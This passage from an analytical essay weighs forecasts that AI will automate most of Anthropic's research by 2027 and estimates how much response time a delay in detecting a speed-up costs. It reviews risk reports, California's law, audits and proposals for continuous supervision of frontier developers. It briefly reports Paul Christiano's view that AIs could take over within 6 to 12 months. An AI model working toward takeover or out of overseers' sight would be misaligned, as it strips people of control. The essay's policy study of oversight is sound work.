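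Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd with similar dates, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

These methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several depend on METR's estimate, and others use staff's reports of their own productivity or Claude's ratings of its own work. If Anthropic's real acceleration is 1.3, several of the forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

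The earlier forecast was less than 4%, and Lifland and colleagues mostly treat the surprise as a sign that their model was wrong. They may be right, but the measurement is uncertain and may be partly at fault too. Keeping only the model runs that match 1.7 means treating that figure as known, although METR's range is about 1.2 to 2.4.

One version of the group's model also requires AI's contribution to have been a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This makes the forecast later, but still allows very different paths after November. The rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November could continue in at least three simple ways. If the factor keeps gaining 0.5 every six months, it will be 2.7 in November 2027. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, it will be 3.4. If the part above 1 keeps growing 3.5-fold every six months, as it did when it went from 0.2 to 0.7, the factor will be 9.6.

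The best argument against the forecasts is that nobody has yet observed the compounding they depend on. One doubling at one company could come from a loop that is too weak to sustain itself, as Naam believes, or from research budgets that can't keep growing so fast. Lifland and colleagues partly answer this with their research-taste extrapolation, which still gives 2027 even though it assumes no further acceleration from automation. A sceptic of that forecast has to doubt either the recent pace or the idea that research taste will keep improving with it.

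Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees more mildly. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who is more alarmed, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

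Mowshowitz advises people to prepare for both a fast 2027 and a slower one. That seems sensible, because the forecasts are too uncertain to rely on a single date, and the earlier dates are plausible enough to prepare for.

### What a six-month delay costs

Suppose it takes six months to detect that a company's pace of progress has doubled. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the company makes 12 months of old-pace progress before anyone knows. If the pace rises steadily from two to four times the old rate during those six months, it averages three times the old rate, and the company makes 18 months of old-pace progress.

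Suppose that when the speed-up starts, a dangerous capability is 24 months away at the old pace. The next table shows how much time people would have to respond after detecting the speed-up. In the last row, the pace keeps rising at the same rate after it reaches 4.

| Pace | Progress during a six-month delay | Time left after six months | Time left if detection takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
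| Old rate | 6 months' worth | 18 months | 21 months |
| Stays at 2 | 12 months' worth | 6 months | 9 months |
| Rises from 2 to 4 in six months | 18 months' worth | About 6 weeks | About 4½ months |

Detecting the change three months sooner hardly matters at the old rate, but if the pace is rising, it roughly triples the time people have to respond. Six weeks might be enough to restrict access to a model, but it is probably too short for a government to pass a law, or for companies to negotiate an agreement if they haven't started already.

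Confirming that the pace has doubled can also take too long. If officials in the last case wait another three months for a clearer trend, the capability will arrive before they act.

### How to get the warning sooner

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each one may describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. If Anthropic starts using a model internally just after one report's cut-off date, the next report could be seven months away. If progress were twice as fast as before, those seven months would bring as much progress as 14 months used to.

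The policy sets a faster deadline for such cases. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. The 30 days start when the company makes that judgement, however long staff have been using the model. Outside review can add more time, since the policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report.

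Laws now cover some internal use as well. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

A summary of risk may still reveal little about the pace of research. Anthropic and METR both judged the risk from the July models to be low, even though METR thought the models might have crossed the acceleration threshold. Chan and colleagues reviewed current reporting rules, including the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. They found that the rules either don't adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or don't specify which indicators it has to report.

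The White House has sought voluntary commitments instead. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

Whether these audits give an earlier warning will depend on what the auditors check and how often. An auditor could confirm that a company restricts access to its models and follows its safety procedures without asking how fast the models are improving. Asking only once a year would be of limited use, because if the pace of progress doubled, two years of ordinary progress could happen between audits.

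Chan and colleagues propose supervision that is closer to continuous. Companies would report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, including how much of their research is done by AI and how quickly their algorithms improve. They would also report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers, which would help in estimating whether the loop can sustain itself. Governments could require outside evaluations before a company uses a new model internally, or place supervisors inside some companies, as the United States does with nuclear plants and banks.

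Confidential reporting would weaken the main argument for secrecy, since a company could give a regulator the kind of details that Anthropic removed from METR's report without revealing them to competitors. The public would have to trust the regulator's judgement, as it now has to trust METR's. Regulators might also misuse the information or their powers. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one.

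One proposal would limit the strongest requirements to companies at the frontier of AI research or above some level of capability. That would spare smaller developers most of the cost. But if the only test were a company's own uncertain threshold, the closest supervision would begin only after the company admitted crossing it.

A regulator could avoid that problem by collecting the same few figures every month from all the leading companies. The most useful would be test scores for every model that staff can use, with the date staff first got access. This would remove the wait for a model's release, which accounts for about four of the nine months outsiders might otherwise need to see a doubling clearly.

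The other five months come from the scatter in the scores, and disclosure can't remove them. An analyst who wanted to give an earlier warning would have to accept more false alarms and rely on signs that change before the models do, such as researchers spending more of their time supervising AI.
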